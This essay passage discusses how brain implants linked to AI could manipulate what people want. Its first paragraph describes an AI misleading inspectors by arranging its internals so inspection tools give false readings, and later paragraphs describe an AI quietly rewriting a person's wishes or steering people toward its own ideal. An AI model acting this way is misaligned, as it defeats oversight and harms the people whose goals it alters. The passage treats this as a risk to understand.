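A brain implant could also change what the person wants. Wait But Why warns that a hacker might alter someone's thoughts or vote without their knowing. niplav thinks the brain would be easier to manipulate through its neurons than through speech, because people have long had to defend themselves against each other's words. An implant that only reads signals would remove this danger, but an AI could still mislead someone inspecting it by arranging its internal workings so that the inspection tools gave false readings.

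A false reading is easier to detect than an altered wish. Suppose a person wants the greenhouse at 20°C, but a false display leads them to heat it to 30°C. An ordinary thermometer would reveal the error, and they would object. If the AI had instead changed their wish to 30°C, every thermometer would match the display, and they would be content. The only evidence would be a record of what they used to want. Chin and colleagues recommend that people write down their goals before using AI extensively and review them periodically without its help. Such a record can show that a wish has changed, but not whether the change was bad, since people also change their minds for good reasons.

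An AI that learns over policies tries out rules for responding to the person and keeps those that best serve its objective. As in the experiments with adaptive machines, it may lead people to its own ideal or to theirs, depending on the objective its designers gave it.

Leading people to the machine's ideal took only ten rounds of about 40 seconds each, and a merged system running for 16 waking hours would have time for 1,440 such rounds a day. A high-bandwidth implant might also give the AI far better information than the position of a mouse, including reactions the person never chose to send. The bandwidth Musk wants for the human's benefit would then make the human easier to lead. If the designers had told the AI to increase the hours people spend using it, they would have set the target, whether or not they had thought of it as one.
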